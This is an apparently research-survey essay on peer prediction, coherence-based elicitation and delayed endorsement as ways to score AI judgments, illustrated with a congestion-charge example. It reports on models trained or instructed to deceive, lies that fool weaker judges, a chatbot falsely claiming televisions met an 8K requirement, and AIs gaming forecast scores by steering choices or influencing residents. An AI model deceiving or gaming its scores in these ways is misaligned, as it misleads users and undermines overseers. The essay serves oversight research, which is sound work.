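| Mechanism | Does a minority earn more by hiding its view? | Can private knowledge earn a reward? | Can a cheap cue pay better than care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for agreement | Yes | Not reliably | Yes |
| Truth serum | No | Yes, if other people's answers partly reflect it | Yes, unless everybody reads the cue identically |
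| Peer prediction with a known prior | No | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
| Many-question score | No | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
| Self-settling market | No | Yes, if later traders' information reflects it | Yes, if later traders rely on the cue |
| Spot checks with fixed pay | No | Yes, if the evaluator can recognise it | No, if the evaluator judges carefully |

### A judge who sees past the cue

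The surface cue matters most for somebody who judges better than the crowd. Suppose residents assess many local measures. The cue points to "fair" for half of them and "unfair" for the other half, and each resident's answer matches it 80 per cent of the time. A judge who always follows the cue therefore agrees with a random resident on 80 per cent of the measures.

A second judge looks more closely and overrules the cue on 30 per cent of the measures, equally often in each direction. On the 70 per cent where she follows it, she agrees with a resident 80 per cent of the time. On the other 30 per cent, she agrees only when the resident also departs from the cue, which happens 20 per cent of the time. Her overall agreement is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

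Both judges say "fair" half of the time, so their agreement across unrelated measures is 0.50. The many-question score is therefore 0.30 for the cue follower and 0.12 for the deeper judge. A careless judge who overruled the cue at random on 30 per cent of the measures would also get 0.12, so the score does not distinguish the deeper judge from the careless one.

Other methods can also score the cue follower above the deeper judge. Liu and colleagues' surrogate scoring rules assume that people's errors are independent given the truth. In this example the residents' answers are independent given the cue, so the method would treat the cue as the truth. It would estimate error rates of 20 per cent for the residents, zero for the cue follower and 30 per cent for the deeper judge. If each resident knows only their own imperfect reading of the cue, the truth serum gives the cue follower an average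 information score of +0.31 and the deeper judge +0.03. If everybody knows exactly where the cue points, both judges score zero.

The deeper judge does better as more residents come to see what she sees. Suppose those residents report the deeper verdict with the same 80 per cent reliability, while the others still follow the cue.

| Residents who see what the deeper judge sees | Deeper judge's agreement | Cue follower's agreement |
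|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 80% |
| 25% | 66.5% | 75.5% |
| 50% | 71% | 71% |
| 75% | 75.5% | 66.5% |

She outscores the cue follower only when more than half of the residents see what she sees, and a simple majority vote would then reach her verdict anyway. The truth serum can reward an informed minority, such as the people who know about Harrisburg, but only if the crowd underestimates its size.

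### Rewarding what the cue leaves out

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) offer the main reply to this objection in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*. They describe earlier peer prediction as a "clever majority vote" that treats information the same whether it takes little or much effort to obtain. For example, most people guess that Florida is the US state closest to Africa, so someone who knows it is Maine has a reason to say Florida too.

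Their solution assumes that people who know more, or try harder, also know what the others believe. Someone who has looked up the answer, Maine, can tell that most people will say Florida, and a student who has read an essay properly can tell what a hurried grader would give it. Each person gives their own answer and, optionally, the answers that a less careful person would give. The mechanism then rewards what a careful answer adds once the less careful ones are known.

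Kong and Schoenebeck illustrate the difference with graders who can check an essay's length and writing, and can also read it for quality. They calculate the mutual information between one grader's findings and a second grader's. It is 0.9190 if the first grader checks only length and writing and 0.9305 if they also read for quality, so a payment based on this total would give the lazier grader almost 99 per cent of the careful grader's reward. Once the second grader's length and writing verdicts are known, however, the careful grader's findings provide 0.0115 of information about the second grader's quality verdict, nearly three times the 0.0041 that the lazier grader's findings provide.

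The payment weights must be lopsided to make use of such a small difference. In the example, the weights that work with the lowest expected payment are about 424 for quality, 0.56 for writing and almost nothing for length. The careful grader earns 5 points, which just covers the effort, while checking only length and writing earns 1.86 for an effort worth 2. Such large weights also magnify the noise in every payment, and choosing them requires knowing how much effort each kind of check takes.

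The same idea lets the deeper judge outscore the cue follower. The council takes only measures on which the cue points to "unfair" and compares her answers with those of a second person who sees the deeper verdict with 80 per cent reliability. They agree 80 per cent of the time on the same measure and about 55 per cent of the time across different measures, so she scores the difference, 0.25. The cue follower answers "unfair" every time, and so matches the second person equally often in both comparisons and scores zero.

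So a score based on peers need not reward the shallow answer. But this depends on the assumption that people who give the deeper answer can also supply the shallower one, and not the reverse, which looks much safer for geography than for politics. When there are many questions, one version of the mechanism infers the ranking from the data, placing one set of answers above another if somebody who gives the first can also supply the second. It could therefore place a believer in homeopathy above the doctors, because the believer also knows what most people say about it. Supporters and opponents of the congestion charge can each recite the other side's answer, so each side would rank above the other.

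Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge that the assumption can fail, for example if less informed people secretly coordinate on something irrelevant, such as the third letter of the third word. They ran no experiments with real people and call such experiments a key next step.

### An answer that only one person gives

Kong and Schoenebeck's mechanism needs at least two people at the highest level so that they can be checked against each other. A judge who is alone there receives no payment for that level. In the single-question version, a person whose findings nobody else reports receives an information score of zero. This is the highest possible score, because this part of the payment only penalises inconsistency, but it gives her no reward for what she alone has seen.

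The truth serum can seem more generous because, on a small panel, an answer that only one person gives can count as surprisingly common. Suppose one person on a panel of twelve says "fair". She expected 10 per cent of the panel to say it, and the other eleven expected 5 per cent. Her answer's share is 8.3 per cent, the geometric mean of the predictions is 5.3 per cent, and she scores ln(0.083/0.053), or +0.45. She would have earned the same score if she had ticked "fair" by mistake. On a panel of a hundred, with the same predictions and still only one person saying "fair", the share falls to 1 per cent and her score to −1.62. Her positive score came from the size of the panel, because one person out of twelve can't make up less than a twelfth of it.

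The theory behind the surprisingly popular answer includes a proof by Prelec and colleagues that the correct answer is always more popular than predicted. The proof doesn't apply to an insight that nobody else had thought possible, because it assumes that respondents know which pieces of evidence a person might have and how likely each is under every possible answer. It also assumes an unlimited number of respondents, so it does cover rare insights. If one person in a thousand would notice a flaw in the charge, everybody allows for that, and in a large enough crowd many people notice it.

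Waggoner and Chen's argument about the transport study also applies here. No payment based on answers can give the lone judge a strict incentive to report what she has seen as long as nobody else's answer depends on it. She would first have to explain it to somebody and change their mind, but most of these mechanisms collect everybody's answers before anyone can talk.

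## What happens when peer prediction is used to score AI systems?

Miller and colleagues' method works only if the council knows what each kind of resident expects the others to say. A language model could supply those expectations, because it can give a probability to any text that might come next. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use one language model this way to score other models' answers without an answer key. They are concerned with models that know more than the people checking their answers and could therefore mislead those people.

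Qiu, Carroll and Allen begin their slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* by asking how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls all the way around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, though 3 seems obvious. Somebody who knows this can guess that others will say 3, while somebody who says 3 has no reason to expect a 4. A layperson who can't solve the puzzle could therefore find the better solver by asking two people to predict each other's answers. As with Kong and Schoenebeck's example of Maine and Florida, this works only if people are honest. Someone who predicts others honestly but answers at random would look like an expert because nobody could predict their answers. Qiu and colleagues therefore ask participants only for an answer and leave the predicting to a third party.

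### The score

1. Several participant models answer the same question separately.
2. The method picks one answer as the source and another as the target.
3. A separate predictor model, which Qiu and colleagues call the "expert", calculates the probability of the target answer twice, once without seeing the source answer and once after reading it.
4. The source's score is ln P(target | source) − ln P(target).
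5. The method repeats this for every pair of participants and every predictor, and averages the results.

If the predictor gives the target answer a 30 per cent chance before reading the source answer and a 60 per cent chance after, the source scores ln 2, or +0.69. If reading it lowers the chance to 15 per cent, the source scores −0.69.

As in the many-question score, the subtraction removes the reward for blind agreement only if the predictor has learned to expect it. Suppose everybody says the congestion charge is unfair while the predictor still expects honest answers. Each source then earns ln(0.714/0.700), or +0.020, about eighteen times what honest residents earn on average. Once the predictor expects everybody to say "unfair", the score falls to zero. In Qiu and colleagues' implementation, the predictor reads both participants' answers to three earlier questions before forecasting,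 so it has some chance to learn the pattern.

The answers in the experiments were free text, often hundreds of words long, and the predictor had to forecast every word, so most of the score comes from the reasoning and not from the final answer. Anything the two texts share can raise the score, such as a step in an argument, a mistake or a habit of phrasing.

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024), whose authors include Kong and Schoenebeck, had already used a language model as the predictor to extend peer prediction from multiple-choice answers to written reviews. One of its mechanisms filters out "shortcut" information, which a reviewer could give without careful reading. Kong and Schoenebeck had proposed the same remedy for essay graders who look only at length and style.

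### Two theorems

Qiu and colleagues first assume that all participants and predictors share a prior. Honest answers and honest probabilities then form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff. The proof adapts Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu's 2023 result for three people. The average score is again the mutual information between two answers, and honesty again means reporting what one believes, even if the belief is wrong.

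A shared prior is, in Qiu and colleagues' view, the biggest barrier to using the method, since people have different experiences and developers train models on different data. Another theorem replaces it with three conditions:

- The priors of participants and predictors are independent draws from the same population of priors.
- Within any one prior, learning one participant's answer changes the probability of another's by at most a fixed factor.
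- Any two priors give the same answer probabilities that differ by at most a fixed factor.

Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by lying, as long as the number of participants and the number of predictors are both at least

16(I + L)/ε · ln((I + L)/ε + |A|/δ)

I and L are the logarithms of the two fixed factors, |A| is the number of possible answers and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

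This number can be very large. Suppose residents' opinions are as weakly related as in the congestion charge example, and any two residents' probabilities for the same answer differ by at most a factor of two. An honest resident earns about 0.001 points on average, so ε should be no larger than that. With δ at 5 per cent, the formula requires about 86,000 participants and as many predictors. A smaller pool might still work, because the formula gives a sufficient number, not necessarily the minimum. But the experiments used only a handful of models at a time, so the theorem can't explain why they succeeded.

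The third condition is also a strong assumption in politics. A resident who thinks nobody could sincerely call the charge fair gives that answer a probability of zero. If her neighbour gives it 30 per cent, no fixed factor can bound the ratio between their probabilities.

### Restoring a model trained to deceive

Qiu and colleagues assembled 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. Every question had a correct answer, which they used only to check the results. The models came from open families released in 2023 and 2024, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

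In the main training experiment, they fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then tried to undo the damage:

1. Four copies of the Llama model answered each question, one of them under instructions to deceive.
2. A predictor with only 0.135 billion parameters scored the answers.
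3. They trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the high-scoring one to the low-scoring one.

The model recovered most of its lost accuracy. Qiu and colleagues also tried the usual alternative, asking another model to grade each answer. Training on these grades restored less accuracy, even when the grading model had 7 billion parameters.

Three of the four copies were honest, so the score had to identify one deceiver among otherwise similar models. The same training hardly changed a Llama model that had not learned to deceive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on the score can recover knowledge a model already has, but it is no evidence that such training can improve a model's judgment beyond its original level.

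Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the score could tell honest answers from deceptive ones by instructing the same model to answer either honestly or with false but highly convincing claims. The ordinary judges did worse than chance against deceivers 5 to 20 times their size, so they tended to grade the lies higher. Peer prediction still worked when the deceivers were more than 100 times the size of the predictor. The pattern also held when the participants came from different model families, and when the deceiver was a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback.

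### The weak juror

Qiu and colleagues explain why a weaker predictor is better at catching lies by comparing the predictor to a juror, the target to a defendant and the source to an informant. If the juror is as capable as the others, she can work out most of the case herself, and the informant's testimony adds little. If the defendant is much cleverer than she is, she has to rely on the informant, so an honest informant helps her a lot and a lying one does serious damage.

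In an invented example, a strong predictor might give the target answer a 90 per cent chance unaided, 95 per cent after hearing from an honest source and 85 per cent after hearing from a deceptive one. The sources would then score +0.05 and −0.06. A weak predictor might start at 30 per cent and move to 70 per cent after the honest source or 10 per cent after the deceptive one. The scores would then be +0.85 and −1.10, which are much easier to tell apart.

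In one test, a strong predictor's scores became misleading, not just uninformative as the analogy suggests. Four participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters answered questions, and Qiu and colleagues measured how strongly each method's scores correlated with whether the answers were correct. The consistency method in the table scores answers by how well they agree.

| Size of predictor or judge (billions of parameters) | 0.135 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
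|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Consistency | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary model judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

With the largest predictor, wrong answers scored higher on average than right ones. This may be because a strong predictor already expects the right answer, so seeing a correct source might raise that answer's probability only from 90 to 95 per cent. But if two weak participants make the same unexpected mistake, one answer might raise the probability of the other from 5 to 40 per cent, which earns 2.08 points.

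Qiu and colleagues say the values in the table are low because the statistic stays low when one variable is continuous and the other is simply right or wrong, even if the scores separate the answers perfectly. That can't be the whole explanation, because if a bell-shaped score perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation would be about 0.8. The scores for right and wrong answers must overlap a great deal.

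The results also depend on which models are paired. When two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered, one honestly and one deceptively, the honest copy scored higher on 80 per cent of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen predictor, but on only 44 per cent with a 3-billion one and 74 per cent with a 7-billion one. Qiu and colleagues advise users to try several predictors on a small set of tasks with known answers and choose the best. A council scoring judgments about fairness would have to choose a predictor on something like traffic questions and hope that it also works for fairness, but the results across subjects make that risky.

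### Science and everything else

Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with average accuracy in each domain. The overall correlation was 0.50, but it varied widely:

| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Science and technical domains together | 0.66 |
| All other domains together | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
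| General knowledge | −0.56 |

These correlations partly reflect model size, since larger models tend to be more accurate and also received higher scores. But in general knowledge, more accurate results tended to get lower scores.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that participants' priors differ less in scientific subjects, which would make honesty easier to reward. If so, the method should do worse on contested political questions, where priors differ most. The humanities questions were exam questions with correct answers, and the score didn't track accuracy even on those, so a council has little reason to trust it on whether a congestion charge is fair.

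A similar pattern appears when models judge the quality of one another's answers directly, which isn't peer prediction. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to rank one another's anonymous answers, combined the rankings and compared the result with human votes on a public website. On a general set of questions, the best combined ranking had an average correlation of 0.37 with the human ranking, compared with 0.31 for the best single model. Agreement was strongest in mathematics and weaker in creative writing. The standard was human preference, so a model that judged writing better than the voters would have appeared less reliable.

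### Who is in the pool

Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceivers among four copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, a single deceiver scored below the honest copies, but deceivers scored higher once at least half of the copies were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter predictor, the honest copies generally still scored higher when half of the copies were deceptive, and results were mixed when three of the four were. Even then, a copy that switched from honesty to deception while the others stayed the same would generally have lowered its score.

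A small predictor can sometimes resist a dishonest majority, but Qiu and colleagues have no general guarantee against collusion because their theorems concern participants who deviate one at a time.

A pool may also contain a misleading majority that nobody planned. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. This happens substantially more often when the models are individually accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. The paper concludes that models' errors are becoming more alike as the models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), whose measure of similarity also counts agreement on right answers, argues that similarity between models makes AI oversight less effective.

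Shared mistakes earn points just as shared truths do. If one model's wrong answer raises the probability of another's identical wrong answer from 15 to 45 per cent, the first answer earns ln 3, or +1.10. A correct answer that lowers that probability from 15 to 5 per cent loses 1.10. Adding more models doesn't help much if they learned from similar text and make similar mistakes. Similar training also makes the independence that Qiu and colleagues' theorem requires doubtful, because the models' priors are not separate draws from a varied population. On a political question, a model that departed from a leaning the others shared would be in the same position as the judge who saw past the shared cue.

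The slides also consider information that only one participant has, as when a single resident has read the transport study. If Alice's knowledge doesn't help the predictor guess Bob's answer, the two probabilities in her score are equal and she earns ln 1, which is zero. Qiu and colleagues propose a pool of participants so large and varied that Alice can never be sure she is the only one who knows. But the reward may still be tiny. If her unusual answer raises the predictor's estimate of the chance that another participant will give it from 1 to 2 per cent, and she agrees with the new estimate, she expects to earn about 0.004 points. The slides acknowledge that this remedy and a similar one for collusion are "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

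They also propose adding people to the pool, both to represent human preferences and to make collusion harder. On the congestion charge, citizens would then be among the targets, and a model would earn points for helping to predict their answers. That would keep the model's answers connected to public opinion, but the model would get no more credit than before for noticing something the citizens had missed.

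### One model's answers against one another

Comparing the answers of a single model is another option. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. Their method, internal coherence maximization, makes the model label a large set of examples as true or false and searches for the set of labels that best hang together:

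1. Give eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable, given all the labels so far.
3. Fix any contradictions, for example if two different answers to the same sum are both "true".
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.

The total score is

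U = α · Σᵢ ln P(labelᵢ | exampleᵢ, all the other labels) − number of contradictions

where α sets the weight of the first part, which Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability. On its own, this part has the same weakness as a payment for agreement, because labelling everything "true" makes every label easy to predict. When Wen and colleagues removed the check for contradictions from a task of choosing the better of two responses, the search almost always ended this way.

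They then fine-tuned the model on its own labels. On a test of common misconceptions it reached 90.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.0 per cent after training on the correct labels. On checking solutions to maths problems it reached 77.0 per cent, compared with 78.1 per cent. In a test that people find harder, the model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right 60 per cent of the time and the model about 80 per cent, which matched its accuracy after training on the correct labels.

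This is stronger evidence than any of the peer-prediction experiments provide that consistency can bring out judgments better than people's, because the method did not use the annotators' weaker judgments. But the researchers needed the bloggers' stated genders to know that the judgments were better.

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another Claude model, used as a production-grade scorer, rated this assistant about as highly on average as one trained with human labels. The assistant trained with the method did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding.

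The method failed when Wen and colleagues secretly defined good poems as those that mentioned the sun. When the model judged which of two poems was better, its accuracy was no higher than chance, because nothing in the task revealed their preference. This shows that the method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model.

Fairness is a prominent concept, but it has more than one coherent meaning. On one view, a measure is fair if people who can afford more pay more, and on another, if everybody pays the same for the same use. A flat congestion charge is unfair on the first view and fair on the second, and someone could use either view to label a hundred local measures consistently. Suppose the model can predict each label from the others with 90 per cent probability under the first view and 80 per cent under the second. Over a hundred measures, the log probabilities add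 up to 100 ln 0.9, or −10.5, for the first view and −22.3 for the second. The search would favour the first view because it is more familiar to the model, which is not a reason to think it is right.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats internal coherence maximization, debate between models and several other techniques as ways of making a model's behaviour as a whole more probable according to the original pretrained model. Under this theory, the pretrained model is the recommended standard because it has learned from the largest available sample of text, which makes it the best practical approximation to the process that produced the data. For maths, that process includes many people checking their work, but for political values it is a record of what people have written and how often, so closeness to that record is doubtful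 evidence that a judgment is right.

### Moral questions

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested internal coherence maximization on moral judgments with four open models. The test used 2,024 items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million everyday judgments by crowdworkers, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. The method's labels were at least 81 per cent accurate for all four models. Fine-tuning on them worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels, and sometimes better.

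Results on a second benchmark, ETHICS, varied by type of question. For the smallest Llama model, accuracy rose from 65 to 86 per cent on commonsense morality, but only from 52 to 60 per cent on utilitarian questions, which ask the model to pick the more pleasant of two situations.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether the models affirmed the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for 213 identities, including political ones. Base models were wrong in 12 per cent of cases, chat models in 10 per cent, and the labels from internal coherence maximization in 4 per cent. This is a useful test of bias, but people disagree much less about whether everyone has the right to a defence in court, whatever their politics, than about whether a congestion charge is fair.

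In the first two tests, "accurate" means agreeing with crowdworkers. The Norm Bank is presented as a record of what participants think, not as a moral standard. ETHICS relied on English speakers hired in the United States, Canada and Britain, and it included only unambiguous items with strong agreement (for example, four annotators out of five). That filter would probably have removed most questions about the fairness of a policy. The tests therefore show that a model can reproduce widely shared moral judgments without human labels. They can't show that its judgments are better than the crowd's, because any answer that improved on the crowd's would count as an error.

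## How could an answer be scored by what citizens later approve?

Alizadeh and colleagues' tests compared a model's answers with what people already thought. Delayed endorsement instead scores a judgment by whether citizens approve of it later, after they have had more information, lived with the consequences or talked the question through. Suppose an AI judges the congestion charge fair while most residents call it unfair, and a year after the charge begins most residents agree with the AI. Delayed endorsement would reward the AI for reaching that judgment before the residents did.

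Researchers have tried out several parts of this idea, mostly on shopping, trivia and fact-checking rather than political values.

### Four things to fix in advance

"Will citizens approve?" is too vague to score. The council needs a number, such as the share of people who approve, and it has to specify which people, what they are approving, when they are asked and how they are prepared beforehand. Each of these choices can change the result.

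The council first has to decide whose approval counts. Suppose 30 per cent of residents drive into the centre and pay the charge. After a year, 30 per cent of them approve of it, compared with 80 per cent of other residents, so approval among all residents is 65 per cent. Commuters from outside the city pay too. If there are a fifth as many of them as there are residents, and they approve at the same rate as the local drivers, counting them lowers approval to 59 per cent. The council also has to decide whether to ask people who moved away because of the charge.

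The score also depends on how long after the decision residents are asked. After a month, they may remember mostly the confusion over payment. After a year, they know what the charge costs them and whether the buses have improved. After ten years, the charge has had time to affect shops and rents, but so much else has changed that few could say which effects came from it. A long delay also makes the score useless for training an AI or for deciding soon whether to trust it.

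Citizens' preparation can range from none, as in an ordinary poll, to two weekends of discussion with experts. The more preparation there is, the more the result depends on who writes the briefing and picks the experts.

Finally, people can approve of the advice, the reasons or the outcome. Suppose the AI recommended the charge because it would cut traffic by a fifth. Traffic falls by only a twentieth, but residents love the buses that the revenue pays for. They might approve of the outcome, reject the reasons and disagree about whether the advice was good. Sensible advice can also turn out badly because of a recession. Approval of the outcome therefore depends on the AI's skill at forecasting and its luck as well as its judgment of values.

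The council should settle all this before the AI gives its advice, because otherwise supporters and opponents of the advice can pick the date and the group that suit them. Similarly, Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), a list of research proposals by Lukas Finnveden, suggests that people may agree to rely on an AI-based method while nobody knows which side it will favour, and then deny that it is reliable once it contradicts them.

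### Rewarding approval or forecasting it

The council could reward the AI for the approval itself. If 58 per cent of the panel approve, the AI gets 0.58 points, so it does best by recommending whatever will end up most popular. Owain Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgment* describes such an agent, which takes the action with the highest approval after slow judgment.

Or the AI could forecast the approval, and the council could score the forecast for accuracy. Suppose the AI recommends the charge and forecasts that 65 per cent of a random panel will approve of it after a year and two weekends of deliberation. The council introduces the charge, waits a year and brings together 200 residents, of whom 116, or 58 per cent, approve. The squared error is (0.65 − 0.58)², or 0.0049. Simple rivals give that number some meaning:

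| Forecast | Share predicted | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 65% | 0.0049 |
| Somebody with no idea | 50% | 0.0064 |
| Somebody who expects no change from a poll before the charge | 40% | 0.0324 |

The AI's forecast scores much better than assuming that opinion won't move, but barely better than a blind guess of 50 per cent. One measure can't show much, because the 200 panellists all lived through the same year and heard the same arguments, so they don't count as 200 separate tests. The council would need forecasts on many different measures.

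The size of the panel also matters. If exactly 65 per cent of the city would approve after the same preparation, a random panel of 200 would typically miss that figure by 3.4 points, and its approval would be 58 per cent or lower only about 2 per cent of the time. The AI's forecast was therefore probably too high. With a panel of 50, chance alone would produce a result that low about a fifth of the time.

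The squared error is a proper score, so the AI does best by stating the share it expects on average. But the score doesn't measure whether the policy is good. An AI that recommends a terrible measure, forecasts 20 per cent approval and is right gets a perfect score. To get advice from accurate forecasts, the council has to add a rule, such as adopting the measure with the highest forecast.

That rule creates a new problem, because nobody can find out how residents would have felt after a year of a measure that never happened. Suppose approval of the charge is equally likely to end up at 45 or 85 per cent, while approval of new bus lanes is certain to be 55 per cent. An honest AI forecasts 65 per cent for the charge, the council adopts it, and the expected squared error is 0.04. If the AI says 50 per cent instead, the council builds the bus lanes, the AI's forecast of 55 per cent for them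 is exactly right, and nobody can check its forecast for the charge. An AI that only maximises its score would therefore steer the council towards predictable measures. An AI scored on approval itself would have recommended the charge, which is more popular on average.

The council can avoid this by testing the AI on measures it has already decided to adopt, so that the forecasts can't affect which ones go ahead. The council could then see how well the AI predicts considered opinion and decide how much to rely on its forecasts for new proposals. Under either version, an AI that talks to residents during the year could also raise its score by influencing them.

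### Predicting a slower judgment

Asking a panel to deliberate about every measure would be expensive. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to reduce this expense by predicting slow judgments from quick ones. They had in mind cases such as a student choosing video lectures. A site can easily record which lectures people click on or like, but the student would rather know what somebody thought after checking the lecturer's sources.

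The project recruited volunteers online for two tasks. In one, people estimated whether a quantity was above or below some figure, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and could not look anything up. In the other, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and could search the web. Each person gave a probability after a short time and could then revise it twice. For the political statements, the limits were 30 seconds, another 90 seconds and another six minutes. The project collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people.

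A program then had to predict the final judgments that Evans and colleagues had held back. Its score was the average squared difference between its prediction and the person's judgment, so a lower score is better.

| Method | Error on political statements | Error on estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Predict that everybody gives the true answer with certainty | 0.242 | 0.216 |
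| Predict the average judgment people give, knowing the true answer | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| Pool other people's judgments of the same question | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| The same, with nearly all slow judgments removed from the training data | 0.127 | 0.114 |

Access to the truth made the program's predictions of people worse if it assumed that they would reach the truth, because many stayed uncertain or got it wrong even after several minutes. The truth helped only when the program also had information about how far people usually fall short of it. Similarly, an AI with perfect knowledge of what is fair would still need to know how residents reason to forecast their delayed endorsement. A forecaster who understood the residents but had no view about fairness could predict their approval more accurately than that AI.

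The last row is more encouraging. Removing the final judgment from 97 per cent of the training cases increased the error only slightly on the political statements. If this also held for council measures, a council could run quick polls on most of them and convene a panel for only a few.

Evans and colleagues say, however, that their data set failed as a test of the idea. Quick and slow judgments were too similar, and the differences between people were hard to tell from noise, partly because the typical participant answered only five questions in each task. The best method ignored the wording of the question and relied entirely on how other people had answered it, so it couldn't predict anything about a new question. Language models were far weaker in 2018, and one that understood the questions might do much better now. Even then, it would be predicting judgments made after only six more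 minutes of thinking, which is far less to go on than a year of paying the charge.

Evans and colleagues asked questions that had right answers, although their method didn't require this. They note that the "truth" about the political statements was only a very slow judgment by professional fact-checkers. They also began collecting researchers' opinions on how useful papers were for the researchers' own work, which is closer to a value judgment, but too few people took part.

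### Seeing the consequences before giving a verdict

Developers commonly train AI assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model to produce the answers that evaluators prefer. Evaluators usually judge an answer right after reading it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can go badly when the value of an answer depends on what happens next.

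They distinguish two ways of estimating how much an answer is worth to somebody. Foresight value uses what the person believes after talking to the AI. Hindsight value uses a simulation of what happens next, run without access to what the AI said. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. A good purchase is worth 0.8 to her and a wrong one −1. A chatbot assures her that a certain set is 8K, and she is now 90 per cent sure, so the answer's foresight value is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.62. The simulation, which leaves out the chatbot's assurance, gives a 10 per cent chance that the set is 8K, so the answer's hindsight value is 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.9, or −0.82. A model trained on foresight value learns to give assurances, which can't raise hindsight value.

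Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that helped people choose products, restaurants or courses. Each user had three options, whose features only the chatbot could see. During training, a larger language model played the users. It talked to the chatbot, chose an option or none, and said which of two conversations it preferred, either straight away or after learning how the choice had turned out. The researchers measured true utility as 0 if the user bought nothing, −1 if the purchase didn't meet the user's requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

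When a chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. In one example, this chatbot claimed that two televisions met an 8K requirement, although none on sale did. The chatbot trained on simulated hindsight said that there were none.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots. Participants rated the service, learned whether what they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could also return the item.

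| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A chatbot that misled people and one that mostly didn't got almost the same immediate ratings, and only the later ratings distinguished them. This is the best evidence here that the timing of approval can matter more than the amount. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so the gap in later ratings comes from those who bought something.

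The method uses delayed endorsement as a reward but simulates the delay, which makes it quick enough for training. The simulation has to be good, though. Liang and colleagues argue that its errors don't harm the AI's honesty, since the AI can't influence them. The errors can still make the AI's advice worse. If the simulation exaggerates how much a congestion charge reduces traffic, an AI trained in it will recommend congestion charges too often.

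The shoppers also discovered a matter of fact, whether a television had the 8K resolution the researchers had told them to want. A year of the charge would reveal facts too, such as what it costs a cleaner on early shifts, but two residents who know that cost can still disagree about whether it is fair.

Many evaluations ask raters to guess about the future instead of collecting a later verdict. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked teachers, counsellors and others with experience of giving advice to rank replies to Reddit users who were struggling with self-discipline. For each of 50 posts, the raters compared two popular human replies with one by GPT-4o and one by GPT-5, without knowing which was which. They ranked the models' replies higher, and the gap was wider when they ranked by likely long-term benefit. But the raters were only predicting that benefit,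 and nobody asked the people who had posted whether the advice had helped.

### Who gives the later verdict

The deliberative poll is the most developed way to find out what a public would think with more information. The method, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised, works roughly as follows:

1. Pollsters ask a random sample of the public for their opinions.
2. The organisers invite the sample to an event, usually lasting a weekend, and send them briefing material that people on different sides have checked for balance.
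3. Participants discuss the issue in small groups with moderators and put their questions to experts who disagree with one another.
4. The pollsters ask the same questions again.

For delayed endorsement, the council would hold the event a year after the charge began. It would also need an ordinary poll at the same time to separate the effect of the year from the effect of the deliberation. If support was 40 per cent before the charge, 50 per cent in an ordinary poll a year later and 58 per cent on the panel, then ten points came with the year and eight with the deliberation. An AI that had forecast 50 per cent would have been right about the public and wrong about the panel, so it has to state whose approval it is forecasting.

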